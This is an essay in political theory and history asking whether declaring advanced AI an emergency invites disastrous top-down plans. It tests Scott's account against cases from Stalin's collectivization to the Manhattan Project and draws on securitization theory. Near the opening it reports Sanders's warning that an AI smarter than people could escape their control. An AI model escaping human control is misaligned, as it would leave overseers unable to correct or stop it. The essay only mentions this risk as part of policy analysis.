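# Does calling advanced AI an existential emergency clear the way for sweeping plans?

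## Scott's account of how crises make sweeping schemes possible

An emergency claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that AI threatens grave harm, that the harm is near, and that normal procedure is too slow to prevent it. Senator Bernie Sanders made such a claim on 2 December 2026, when he told the US Senate that AI is "a national emergency". His statement did not change the law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

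Behind the speech lies the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. Experts do not agree that any such system exists yet, and Sanders put the danger conditionally in the remarks that appear in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026): if AI becomes smarter than people, it could escape their control. (The bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar draws the line lower. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, count as superintelligent any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.)

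In *Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998), the Yale political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott asked why governments that set out to improve people's lives had so often ruined them. His examples included the Great Leap Forward in China, the collectivization of Russian farming, and the forced resettlement of peasants into villages in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. He thought that the planners mostly meant well, and that they met the least opposition in times of war, revolution and economic collapse. If he was right, persuading a country that it faces a crisis like these might weaken whatever normally stops a bad plan, even when the person doing the persuading is sincere.

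### The four elements

Scott traced the worst episodes to four elements and held that a full-fledged disaster needs all of them.

Scott began with the administrative ordering of nature and society through censuses, land registers, standard measures and permanent surnames. These let an official understand a population from an office, a quality he called legibility. A land register gives a simplified record of who holds which field so that the state can tax it. Once the state gives the register's categories the force of law, people have to hold land in the way the register describes. Scott regarded these as ordinary tools. A government needs them to deliver relief to the poor, and it can use the same lists to round up a minority. In his account, they supply the *capacity* for large-scale social engineering.

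High modernism, Scott's name for an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign a whole society by scientific plan, supplies the *desire* for sweeping schemes. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) described it more bluntly as the belief that a bureaucrat with a map knows best and can move people around as if on a chessboard. Scott insisted that high modernism was a faith that borrowed the authority of science without its scepticism. Its adherents came from left and right, and his list includes Lenin, the Shah of Iran, the architect Le Corbusier and the American defence secretary Robert McNamara.

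Planners who are confident that their plan is scientifically correct conclude that only the people who understand it are fit to rule, and that anyone who objects must be educated or removed. They see bargaining between competing interests as interference with the right answer. The more certain they are about a better future, the more easily they justify sacrifices now.

An authoritarian state supplies the *determination*, because it is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design. The last element is a "prostrate civil society", a population too weakened or disorganised to resist, which gives planners what Scott called the "leveled social terrain" on which to build.

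In Scott's account, disaster requires several conditions together, which limits the ways an emergency claim could do harm. Every rich democracy already has detailed records and plenty of ambitious experts. He argues that these are lethal only when somebody can impose a plan by force on people who cannot push back. A claim that AI is an emergency would therefore have to do harm by loosening the limits on state coercion or by weakening the people who would resist.

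Scott's wording varies on what kind of state such schemes need. His introduction requires an authoritarian state, but his third chapter, which counts three elements because it treats administrative ordering as part of high modernism, mentions only the unrestrained use of the modern state's power. The looser version is more worrying for a democracy, because a government that suspended its own limits for two years could meet it without anyone calling the country a dictatorship.

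The four elements explain why such schemes went ahead. Scott argued separately that they failed because planners ignored the practical, local knowledge that farms and cities depend on. DeLong complained that this part largely repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued decades earlier that no central board could gather the scattered knowledge of the people on the spot. His complaint about credit is fair, but it doesn't undermine the four elements. Planners lack this knowledge in calm times too, and a crisis matters because it affects whether anyone can stop them when they are wrong.

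### What a crisis changes

Scott called war, revolution, depression and struggles for national liberation the most fertile soil for the kind of state he feared. He described several mechanisms in a few sentences, and they are best considered separately because they don't all depend on the same facts.

Emergency conditions make it easier for rulers to seize emergency powers and act without the consent they would normally need. They often discredit the previous regime, which makes its institutions harder to defend. They tend to bring forward elites who reject the past and have revolutionary plans for everyone else. They also weaken civil society directly. Scott does not say how in that passage, but the obvious way is that war and economic collapse kill, scatter and impoverish the people who would otherwise organise. Emergencies also make the population more receptive to a new order.

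A population that could stop a plan but supports it is easy to confuse with one too weak to stop a plan it opposes, and the difference matters in a democracy. Voters who believe a warning about AI and elect people who promise drastic action have used their power, though perhaps unwisely.

A speech could plausibly have some of these effects without a war or a collapse behind it. A speaker cannot scatter a village or bankrupt a trade union by calling something an emergency, but can persuade people that ordinary procedure is inadequate, give a ruler a pretext for taking exceptional powers, and raise the standing of those who want to start again from nothing. In his conclusion, Scott wrote that planners faced the least opposition when other forms of coordination had failed or *seemed* inadequate to the task. The word "seemed" leaves room for a claim of emergency to have some of the effects of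 a crisis.

In Scott's account, a crisis only makes sweeping schemes possible. His examples are actual wars, revolutions and depressions, so using his account to argue against emergency talk about AI extends it beyond those cases. He also stated the mechanisms as tendencies ("typically", "frequently", "often") and drew them from schemes he had picked because they failed. That is a weak basis for estimating how often a crisis leads to a disastrous scheme, let alone how often a warning does.

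### Reluctant planners and powerful ones

Some of the crises on Scott's list, such as war and depression, push governments into planning whether or not they want to plan. He wrote of an element of *force majeure*, or outside compulsion. Even the United States and Britain became directly administered societies while they mobilised for war. In the 1930s, liberal states experimented with economic planning because they had to relieve distress and keep their popular legitimacy. Scott thought that rebuilding a country after a war might also force its government to plan.

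Revolution and colonial rule also gave planners unusual power. Revolutionaries have defeated the old state, often have a mandate from their supporters to remake society, and face a population with little capacity to resist. Their followers may also expect the world to begin anew. Late colonial governments had authoritarian power without needing a revolution, and they combined it with a doctrine of improving their subjects' welfare. Colonial rule fits poorly on a list of crises because it could last for generations. Its inclusion suggests that the underlying factor is the balance of power between planners and the people subject to their plans, and that an emergency is one of several ways to shift that balance toward the planners.

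A warning about AI in a working democracy resembles war or depression more than revolution, because it puts pressure on a government whose institutions are still standing. That is the milder kind of crisis, but it was not harmless in the First World War, when the idea of wartime planning outlasted the war itself. The industrialist Walther Rathenau ran Germany's office for raw materials, and his rationing of materials and transport kept the army supplied long after most observers had expected collapse. Engineers and planners in several countries concluded that the same energy could remake society in peacetime, when no emergency required it. Lenin took the German war economy as a prototype for a socialist one.

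### What holds planners back

A crisis might weaken the checks that let people outside the planning body stop or change a plan. These include elections, legislatures, courts, the press, private owners and protest. Scott named three barriers that had held back high modernism in liberal democracies.

One restraint Scott described is the private sphere, the idea that the state may not legitimately interfere in a certain area of life. He admitted that officials had long encroached on it, but it still restrained planners, either because they believed in it themselves or because they feared a political backlash.

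Another is the private economy, together with the doctrine that goes with it. Liberal economists held that a free market protects property and creates wealth, and also that an economy is far too complex for any hierarchy to manage in detail. A ruler who accepts this has a reason not to try. (Hayek's argument comes in at this point, and Scott does cite him, though too sparingly for DeLong's taste.)

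Scott considered working representative institutions "by far" the most important barrier. He drew on the economist Amartya Sen's argument about famine. Rulers do not go hungry, so they need some other reason to care about hunger. A free press makes the hunger public, and elections give rulers a reason to act on it. Planners in a democracy likewise must accommodate local opinion or risk having voters undo their schemes.

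Scott doesn't argue for the ranking at length, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. The private sphere and the doctrine that the economy is unmanageable restrain planners largely through their own beliefs, which they might set aside in an emergency. Elections restrain even planners who hold neither belief. The private sphere also depends on representation, because officials fear a political storm only if the public can hurt them.

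The word "working" matters here because a legislature can keep meeting through a crisis and approve whatever it receives. Sanders asked Congress to act, so his proposal would have to go through the strongest of these barriers, but a frightened Congress might not examine it properly.

### What Scott conceded

Scott did not oppose planning as such, or think high modernism dangerous in itself. He thought it could spur reform in parliamentary societies where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. He also wrote that citizens seeking help and protection had supported virtually every high-modernist intervention of the nineteenth century, and that everyone alive still benefits from them. Doctors and public-health engineers who knew how to save millions of lives often ran into popular prejudice and entrenched interests. Resistance can therefore do harm too, since people can use the same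 means to stop a good plan as a bad one.

Scott's second concession is that there may be no alternative to planning when a single goal, such as winning a war, is urgent enough to override the rest. But he adds that even then the plan presumes a heroic degree of certainty about the future and about which means will lead to which ends, and that planners have often had to adjust or abandon such plans.

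People who call AI an emergency are, in effect, claiming this second concession. If superintelligence is close and could end human control of the world, then preventing that is as urgent as winning a war, and "we have no time for the usual procedure" becomes a serious argument. That argument conflicts with Scott's closing advice that planners take small steps, stand back and observe before the next one, and prefer interventions they can undo. Someone who believes that the first failure with superintelligence would be the last will answer that planners would have no chance to stand back and observe.

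Scott's advice does not obviously favour either side of that dispute. A centrally run worldwide halt to AI development might be a sweeping plan, meaning one that remakes a large part of an industry at once and is hard to reverse. Building superintelligence might be one too, and much harder to reverse. Scott wrote that his conclusions applied to market-driven standardization as much as to bureaucratic uniformity, so being private does not exempt the companies doing the building.

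The concession about urgency depends on whether the danger is real, but the worry about civil society does not, since the wars that gave planners their opening were real. A true warning about AI could still free a government to do something ruinous, and a false one could pass without anybody acting on it. It therefore takes separate evidence to establish whether the warning is true and whether calling advanced AI an emergency weakens the checks on the people who would act on the warning.

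## Whether Scott's own cases needed an emergency

Several of the worst schemes in Scott's book did not begin during a crisis, which counts against the idea that crises open the way for sweeping schemes. The two deadliest he names, Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward, began in peacetime, roughly a decade after the wars and revolutions that had brought their governments to power. For each case, it helps to know what crisis existed, whether the planners had caused or exaggerated it, and who could have stopped them.

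### Germany's war economy

The German mobilisation of 1914 fits Scott's account of how a crisis leads to a plan, and the plan largely worked. Rathenau introduced rationing because a British blockade had cut Germany off from imported metals and nitrates. He did not cause the emergency, although the government he served had helped to start the war.

The German opposition stood aside, so nobody had to crush it. Parliament voted the money for the war, the parties and trade unions agreed to a political truce, and army commanders held special powers under a law on states of siege. But deputies and unions kept some bargaining power. When the army wanted to conscript civilian workers in 1916, they made it accept workers' committees and arbitration boards in return. The planners fed civilians badly, and hungry workers struck in large numbers in January 1918.

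### Soviet collectivization

Russia did have an emergency on Scott's scale between 1917 and 1921, and it made the countryside harder to control. Villagers seized the landlords' fields, ran their own affairs and hid land from the tax collector. Scott says the Bolsheviks had 494 peasant members in all of Russia at the time of the revolution. He cites an estimate that more than 150 separate uprisings followed when armed bands came for grain in 1918. Lenin considered the peasant risings a greater threat than all the White armies, and in 1921 the party gave up and let peasants trade freely again. This loss of control is the reverse of Scott's general claim about revolutions, and it happened because the revolution had destroyed the old state before the new one could reach the villages.

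The Soviet party helped create the emergency that came before collectivization. Britain broke off diplomatic relations in 1927, and Soviet leaders warned that war might start at any moment. No foreign power was preparing an invasion, though the leaders seem to have half believed their own warnings. The scare encouraged peasants to hoard grain, which they already had reason to withhold because the state paid so little for it. In 1928 the official price was a fifth of the market price. As a result, the towns were short of grain despite a fair harvest.

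*The 1927 Soviet War Scare*, which draws on reports the political police sent to the leadership, argues that the scare was one significant cause of collectivization among several. By the autumn of 1927, the police and the party had concluded, "not without some evidence", that a growing number of peasants wanted a showdown. Of Scott's cases, collectivization comes closest to one in which an emergency claim did damage by itself. But the people who acted on the claim already controlled the police, the press and the only legal party.

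Stalin answered the shortage with arrests and seizures, and late in 1929 the party decided to collectivize all peasants. Scott thinks it decided this in the heat of the struggle over grain, although the Bolsheviks had always wanted large farms run like factories. Stalin sent 25,000 urban Communists into the villages with full powers. Estimates of the deaths, including those from the famine that followed, range from 3 or 4 million to more than 20 million. Peasants fought back but could not stop the plan, and the country lost more than half its livestock.

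Collectivization also removed the means of resisting it. The party broke up the village commune, which had organised opposition to grain seizures, and closed the markets, churches and mills where people met. Soviet planners therefore did much to create the prostrate civil society that Scott describes.

### The Great Leap Forward

Scott doesn't devote a chapter to the Great Leap Forward. China was at peace when the campaign began in 1958, and its first five-year plan had just ended with most targets met. A few months earlier, Mao Zedong had announced that China would overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years, a deadline he set out of ambition rather than in response to an outside danger.

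Mao did use danger once the campaign was under way. In August 1958 he ordered the shelling of islands held by the rival government on Taiwan, and he told colleagues that international tension helped mobilise people. By the end of that year officials had put nearly all rural households into some 26,000 communes.

Resistance had collapsed before the Great Leap Forward started. In 1957 the party had branded about half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticisms it had invited. Local officials learned to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on these false figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a new purge. Single-party rule had left nobody in a position to challenge the harvest figures, and the worst year of the famine followed. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from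 about 15 million to more than 40 million.

### Tanzania and Ethiopia

In 1973, Tanzania was not emerging from a war, revolution or economic collapse. Drought and high oil prices hit the country around the time its villagization campaign began, but President Julius Nyerere had been urging people to live in villages since 1962. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to move. Few people moved, and in December 1973 he made village living compulsory.

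The officials who carried out the order acted as if they were responding to an emergency. They called the campaign Operation Planned Villages and used the army and militia to transport people. One of them said that the state could not sit back while most Tanzanians led a "life of death". In the Dodoma region, where people remembered the famine of 1969, officials had already let it be known that only villagers would receive famine relief.

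As in China, the party had suppressed organised opposition before the campaign. The Ruvuma Development Association linked fifteen communal villages that local activists had founded, and Nyerere had once held one of them up as a model. After the association's members protested against an order to grow tobacco, the party banned it in 1968 and took its assets. The campaign moved at least 5 million people. Scott judges it an economic and ecological failure. He considers it far less destructive than Stalin's campaign, partly because the state was too weak to enforce it and partly because peasants fled, smuggled and worked slowly.

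Ethiopia had real crises. Marxist officers had taken power in 1974, they were fighting rebels in the north, and their own campaigns had worsened the famine of 1983–85. The government used the famine to justify moving about 600,000 northerners to the south and west. But when villagization began on a national scale in 1985, the country's leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, justified it by saying that scattered peasants could not build socialism. By March 1986 the government claimed to have settled 4.6 million people in new villages. People sometimes had to move only three months after the first announcement. Refugees in Somalia told interviewers that the real purpose was to watch them and prevent rebellion. Scott thinks villagization helped cause the revolts that later overthrew the regime.

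### Brasília

No emergency prompted Brazil to build its new capital. Juscelino Kubitschek, the elected president from 1956 to 1961, promised fifty years of progress in five. His architects separated housing, work and traffic into zones on an empty plateau nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The state planning agency controlled all the land, so it did not have to bargain with owners or neighbours.

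After Brasília was planned, more than 60,000 labourers came to build it. Many stayed, squatted and organised for land titles and services, which politicians had reason to grant because squatters might vote as a bloc. By 1980 three-quarters of the inhabitants lived in settlements that the planners had never intended. Residents of the planned part complained that it had no street corners. These failures were much less serious than a famine, and Scott credits a reasonably competitive political system with giving the squatters their foothold.

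### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Scott drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity across parts of seven American states, but cut it for length. The TVA would have been a useful test because it began in a real emergency under a government that still faced elections and courts.

The Depression did make the TVA possible. Senator George Norris had spent the 1920s trying to get the federal government into the power business on the Tennessee River, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover had each vetoed a bill to do so. Roosevelt signed the TVA Act in May 1933, within his first hundred days, when about a quarter of American workers had no job.

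The checks kept working after that. Shareholders and power companies took the TVA to the Supreme Court, which decided against them in 1936 and 1939. Congress investigated the agency in 1938, after Roosevelt dismissed its chairman, and never passed his 1937 proposal for seven similar authorities elsewhere. But the checks protected some people much better than others. Thousands of families lost their homes to the reservoirs, tenants who owned no land received little compensation for moving, and the agency kept black families out of its model town.

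British colonial officials, who did not answer to voters, later planned a smaller version of the TVA in the Shire Valley of what is now Malawi, with dams and model villages. Scott reports that the project's plans for settlement and farming failed almost completely. The two places differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but the failure is consistent with his view that representative institutions matter most.

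### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the atomic bomb grew out of a warning about a new technology. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, telling Roosevelt that an enormously powerful bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was pursuing it. The fear was reasonable, but Germany never came close to building one. After the United States entered the war, the army took over the work, and General Leslie Groves ran it from September 1942. The programme produced a working bomb in July 1945, after spending about 2 billion dollars and employing more than 120,000 people at its peak.

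The Manhattan Project, in which a central authority met its goal under extreme urgency, is a weaker counterexample to Scott than it looks, because the goal was unusually narrow. Groves had to make a device explode, not change how millions of people farmed or lived. His scientists also hedged by pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once and making plutonium as well. When they found in 1944 that their plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type design, they reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around a different one. That is closer to the caution Scott recommends than to the certainty he feared. The project is therefore little evidence of what happens when an emergency government tries to remake a society.

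The Manhattan Project does offer good evidence about checks on government power. The United States in 1943 had a functioning Congress, courts and press, and officials avoided their scrutiny by keeping the project secret. The army took the money from broadly worded appropriations, so most members of Congress voted for it without knowing its purpose. A handful of congressional leaders learned the secret in 1944. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, asked in 1943 about the huge plant at Hanford in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

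The project harmed some people who did not know its purpose. The government took land from several thousand residents for Hanford and the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and some had only weeks to leave. Doctors connected with the project began injecting hospital patients with plutonium in 1945, mostly without informed consent. Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms, and the public did not learn the extent of the releases until 1986.

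Secrecy also made it hard to ask whether the emergency still existed. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because of this, and security officers told him not to discuss his reason with his colleagues. The work went on, with Japan as the likely target. In July 1945 about seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused published terms of surrender. The petition had to pass through the project's own chain of command and did not reach Truman before the bombing. Voters and legislators couldn't ask whether the emergency was over, because they didn't know there was a question to raise.

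After the war, Congress still did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate on atomic weapons. Lobbied by atomic scientists who wanted civilian control, it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from that cooperation. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that he would not have proposed it had he known about the agreement.

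### The cases compared

| Scheme | Outside crisis at the start | Planners' part in the crisis | Who could resist | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German mobilisation, 1914–18 | World war and blockade | None by Rathenau; the government helped start the war | Parliament and unions, which mostly cooperated | Army supplied, civilians hungry |
| Soviet collectivization, from 1929 | None by 1929 | Exaggerated war scare; prices that discouraged grain sales | Peasants, without courts or free elections | Millions of deaths, stagnant farming |
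| Great Leap Forward, 1958–61 | None | Taiwan Strait crisis, after the launch | Almost nobody after the 1957 purge | Famine, with at least 15 million deaths |
| Tanzanian villagization, 1973–76 | No war or collapse; some drought | Language and methods of an emergency | Peasants, by flight and evasion | At least 5 million people moved; economic failure |
| Ethiopian villagization, from 1985 | Civil war and famine | Army campaigns that worsened the famine | Armed rebels; refugees | Millions moved; later revolts |
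| Brasília, 1956–60 | None | None | Voters and squatters | City built; most people outside the plan by 1980 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, from 1933 | Depression | None | Courts, Congress and power companies | Dams and power; no copies elsewhere in the country |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | World war | None by the planners; mistaken fear of a German bomb | Institutions that did not know about it | Bomb built; lasting harm hidden for decades |

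The three schemes that responded to a large external crisis (the German war economy, the TVA and the Manhattan Project) all met their main aims. The four that ruined or ended the most lives faced either no large crisis or one that the government had helped create. This doesn't show that real emergencies make planning safe, since the TVA and the Manhattan Project were included in this comparison partly because they succeeded. Still, the presence of a crisis is a poor way to tell the disasters from the rest.

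People's inability to resist explains Scott's cases better than an emergency does. In the Soviet Union, China, Tanzania and Ethiopia, a ruling party or military government had already shut down the lawful ways of opposing it. One-party rule weakened people's ability to resist, as Scott says war does, and it could do so in an ordinary year.

Wars and revolutions may still matter indirectly. Collectivization began twelve years after the Bolshevik revolution, the Great Leap nine years after the Communist victory in China, and full villagization in Ethiopia eleven years after the coup. In each case an upheaval produced a government that few people could oppose, and that government chose when to start the scheme. Tanzania fits less well, because it gained independence peacefully and became a one-party state afterwards.

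Planners also rushed without an emergency. Tanzanian planners in Dodoma had one day to design each village. Three Americans laid out a wheat farm of some 500,000 acres in southern Russia in two weeks, working from a Chicago hotel room. British officials allowed nine weeks for surveying, much of it from the air, before committing to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyika for peanuts. By 1950 that scheme had produced fewer nuts than its managers had sown. Scott attributes the speed of the Tanzanian village program partly to a belief that a sudden shock would make peasants easier to remake.

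### A book about failures

Scott's choice to study failures matters most for the question of how often emergency plans go wrong. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 16 of the 20 worst state schemes of the last century began in emergencies. If governments launched 800 emergency plans in that period, 2 per cent of them ended that way, but if they launched 40, the share was 40 per cent. Judging whether emergencies make plans more dangerous also requires the number of plans launched in calm times. If there were 4,000, the other four disasters give a rate of 0.1 per cent. With 800 emergency plans, each would then be twenty times as likely to end in disaster as a calm-time plan, even though 98 per cent of them avoided it. Scott has neither count and doesn't claim to.

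The objection applies to some of Scott's claims more than others. A collection of disasters is the right sample for testing whether an emergency is *necessary* for disaster, and a single clear case without an emergency shows that it isn't. Testing whether an emergency is *sufficient*, or how much it raises the risk, requires looking at emergencies and counting how many ended in disaster.

The economist Paul Seabright made a related complaint when he reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1999. He began with a couple who knew nothing about wine when they bought a vineyard in the Languedoc in the 1970s. They followed the advice of two professors, and the wine was a great success. Seabright argued that everyone who hears the story expects it to end badly, because we like stories in which textbook knowledge fails. He thought Scott had given in to this taste without noticing.

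Seabright agreed with Scott that planners have done great damage by mistaking visual tidiness for good order. He objected to a broader argument, which he thought Scott never quite stated, that all plans based on simplification are bound to fail. He thought Scott made this seem plausible by grouping unlike cases, treating modern scientific farming and Stalin's collective farms as if they had failed in the same sense. He gave falling infant mortality as an example of what systematic knowledge had achieved, largely by displacing folk practice.

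Seabright did not discuss emergencies, but his complaint carries over to them. A rationing system that prevents hunger makes a dull story, and few readers could name one. A book that collected those would leave a very different impression of what governments do in a crisis. (The vineyard is a hand-picked story as well, and its owners had volunteered. If the professors had been wrong, the couple would have lost their money and nobody would have lost a village.)

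Scott never answered this review directly in the exchanges that followed, though some of his replies to other critics bear on it. In Cato Unbound (2010), an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, he denied defending all local practice, since it often includes oppression. He repeated that legibility is not bad in itself, and suggested judging standardization by how coercive it was. These replies reject the sweeping claim Seabright had attributed to him, but they don't supply the missing successes.

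Seabright also accused Scott of offering sound bites about markets. In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2007) defended Scott on markets, though against DeLong's criticism rather than Seabright's. Farrell wished that Scott had developed his disagreement with Hayek more explicitly, but found the reasons for it in the book and thought them compelling in some respects. His defence concerns whether markets can do the same damage as states, so it does not resolve the problem of selection.

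### How strong the premise is

A scheme can be disastrous without an emergency. The Great Leap Forward is enough to show this, and the Tanzanian case supports it. Scott never said otherwise, since calling crises the most fertile soil for such schemes leaves room for other conditions. People who cite him as saying that an emergency is necessary are going beyond his text.

An emergency isn't sufficient either. The United States and Britain planned extensively during the Second World War, but both still held free elections in 1945 or soon after. During the Depression, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority and then refused to repeat it.

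The cases still support the claim that an emergency favours sweeping plans, and they suggest three ways it can do so. It can get a plan past opposition that had blocked it for years, as with the TVA. It can justify secrecy that leaves the bodies meant to check a plan in place but uninformed, as with the Manhattan Project, a route that Scott does not discuss. And it can install a government that later faces no opposition, which is the slowest of the three routes and the deadliest. Nobody can tell from these cases how much an emergency raises the odds of disaster.

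The evidence is even thinner for emergencies that exist mainly as claims. The war scare of 1927 worked in a dictatorship. The closest case in a democracy is Einstein's letter, but the United States had entered a world war by the time the army took over the project the letter prompted.

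## Real emergencies, claimed emergencies and emergency powers

Scott wrote about societies that a war, a revolution or a depression had already damaged. People who warn about AI are describing damage that hasn't happened, so a listener who doubts them can't check the claim by looking for the damage. This difference is easy to miss because people use "emergency" to mean a danger, the announcement of a danger, and the legal powers that sometimes follow the announcement.

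A real emergency is a situation in which grave harm is near and people could still prevent or limit it by acting faster than usual. An emergency claim, such as the one in Sanders's speech, is only a statement that such a situation exists. An emergency power is a legal authority that exists only while a declaration of emergency is in force.

Sometimes a real emergency, a claim of emergency and emergency powers occur together. When fires spread across the Australian state of Victoria in January 2026, the state government declared a "state of disaster" in 18 council areas, according to Climate Safety's *Denial meets reality* (2026). The declaration allowed ministers to order people out of their homes.

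Real emergencies, claimed emergencies and emergency powers can each occur without the others. During China's famine of 1959, officials did not claim an emergency but reported record harvests. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, claimed an emergency that was not real when he told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors who searched the country after the American invasion found no stockpiles.

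An emergency power can also outlast its emergency. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the declaration each year. By contrast, Sydney's council gained no new authority when it declared a climate emergency in 2019, because the declaration did not have the effect of a "state of emergency" (Crikey, 2019). Sanders's speech to the Senate likewise claimed an emergency without creating any new authority.

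### Claims and their audiences

In *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein urged scholars to study emergency claims instead of emergencies. In her account, particular people make these claims to particular audiences, who can accept, ignore or reject them. On this view, politics consists of many such claims competing for attention.

She separates emergencies from disasters, in which the bad outcome has already happened. In her terms, the wars and collapses on Scott's list were disasters, while Sanders was claiming an emergency, and his listeners had not yet lost anything.

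Rubenstein calls emergency claims "Janus-faced" because both weak and powerful people can use them. Her notes cite two responses to gun violence in Chicago in 2014. The civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson called it an "emergency state" and complained that there was no plan for reconstruction, while the commentator Roland Martin wanted the National Guard sent in.

She also argues that emergency claims tend to favour people whose trouble is new. Audiences usually compare a situation with the past, so people whose lives have always been bad struggle to have their condition recognised as an emergency. She does not object to claimants who arouse fear or pity, provided they don't coerce or manipulate their listeners. By that standard, a frightening speech about AI can be democratic.

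### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a narrower and more dangerous kind of claim in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitization. A speaker with some standing says that something valuable, such as a nation, will not survive unless people act at once, and asks for permission to break the normal rules. This is only a "securitizing move". If the relevant audience accepts the argument, the issue becomes securitized, and leaders can justify measures that people would otherwise have refused, such as secrecy or detention without trial. An issue can be securitized even if no one adopts such measures, as long as the argument has won enough support to make them possible.

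Powell's speech shows why it matters which audience accepts the claim. He failed to persuade the Security Council, which never authorised an invasion. But the president needed the support of Congress and the public. Congress had voted for war powers four months before the speech, and most Americans supported the war when it began.

Securitization theory does not address whether a threat is real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a successful securitization means only that people were persuaded to see something as a threat. Buzan and his colleagues still thought securitization was usually a bad sign, because it meant ordinary politics had failed to deal with the problem. The law professor Craig Martin (2022) writes in *Climate Change and Global Security* that critics associate it with a stronger executive, suspended rights, secrecy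 and state violence.

People can also talk about danger without asking anyone to suspend the rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threat, which points to an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from the language of risk, which justifies precautions and safety margins. They coded 25 American texts about AI and found both. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the most frequent labels were "risk", at 42 per cent, and "regulation", at 20 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk and think it leads to more durable cooperation. Their evidence is about how officials, experts and journalists talk, so it can't show which language led to better policy.

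The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, gave the audience a much smaller role. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) by saying that whoever decides on the exception is sovereign. He reasoned that no constitution can describe every danger in advance, so somebody has to judge when the normal rules stop applying, and that person holds the real power. Schmitt's claim fits Stalin in 1929 better than Sanders, who could say there was an emergency but had no power to decide the matter. It is also weaker as a general rule than it sounds, because a constitution can let one body declare an emergency and require another to approve it.

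### Saving the nation or saving humanity

Anyone who claims an emergency also has to say who is in danger. The political scientist Nathan Sears examined in his doctoral research how claims about threats to a nation differ from claims about threats to humanity. According to the abstract in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. He studied the attempt at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

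In each case he found that the great powers were weighing two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology threatens humanity and rivals have to restrain themselves together, while in the other, a rival threatens the nation, which has to get ahead. He concluded that cooperation fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology. Which fear prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what the leaders personally believe.

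The national story usually wins, though how often depends on what counts as success. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, summarised the results in *Nathan Sears* (2023). Sears thought that the great powers had agreed to act on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, climate change, AI or the loss of biodiversity. Belfield doubted that biological weapons belonged among the successes, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov say in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to rally the world against nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded.

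Sears's theory may be circular. When governments refuse to cooperate, a historian will nearly always find officials talking about rivals, and that talk may be an excuse for the refusal and not its cause. But whether or not Sears is right, a government that sees a threat to the nation can act alone by spending money, classifying research and building faster, while one that sees a threat to humanity also has to persuade its rivals. The plan in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which presents superintelligence as a contest that America must win, would therefore be much easier to carry out than a worldwide halt.

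Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether a security policy made in humanity's name would safeguard people or globalise power. Sears himself worried about this, and Belfield quotes him asking who defines "humanity", and for what ends.

### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

The physicists who built the atomic bomb provide a rare test of an existential claim that came with a plan for the whole world. They began to organise in the autumn of 1945, and by the end of the year they had a federation and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1946 Einstein became chairman of a fundraising body called the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. The scientists told the public that there was no defence against the bomb, that no secret would keep other countries from building one, and that only international control could prevent a catastrophic war. They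 were right about the timetable. General Groves had suggested that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

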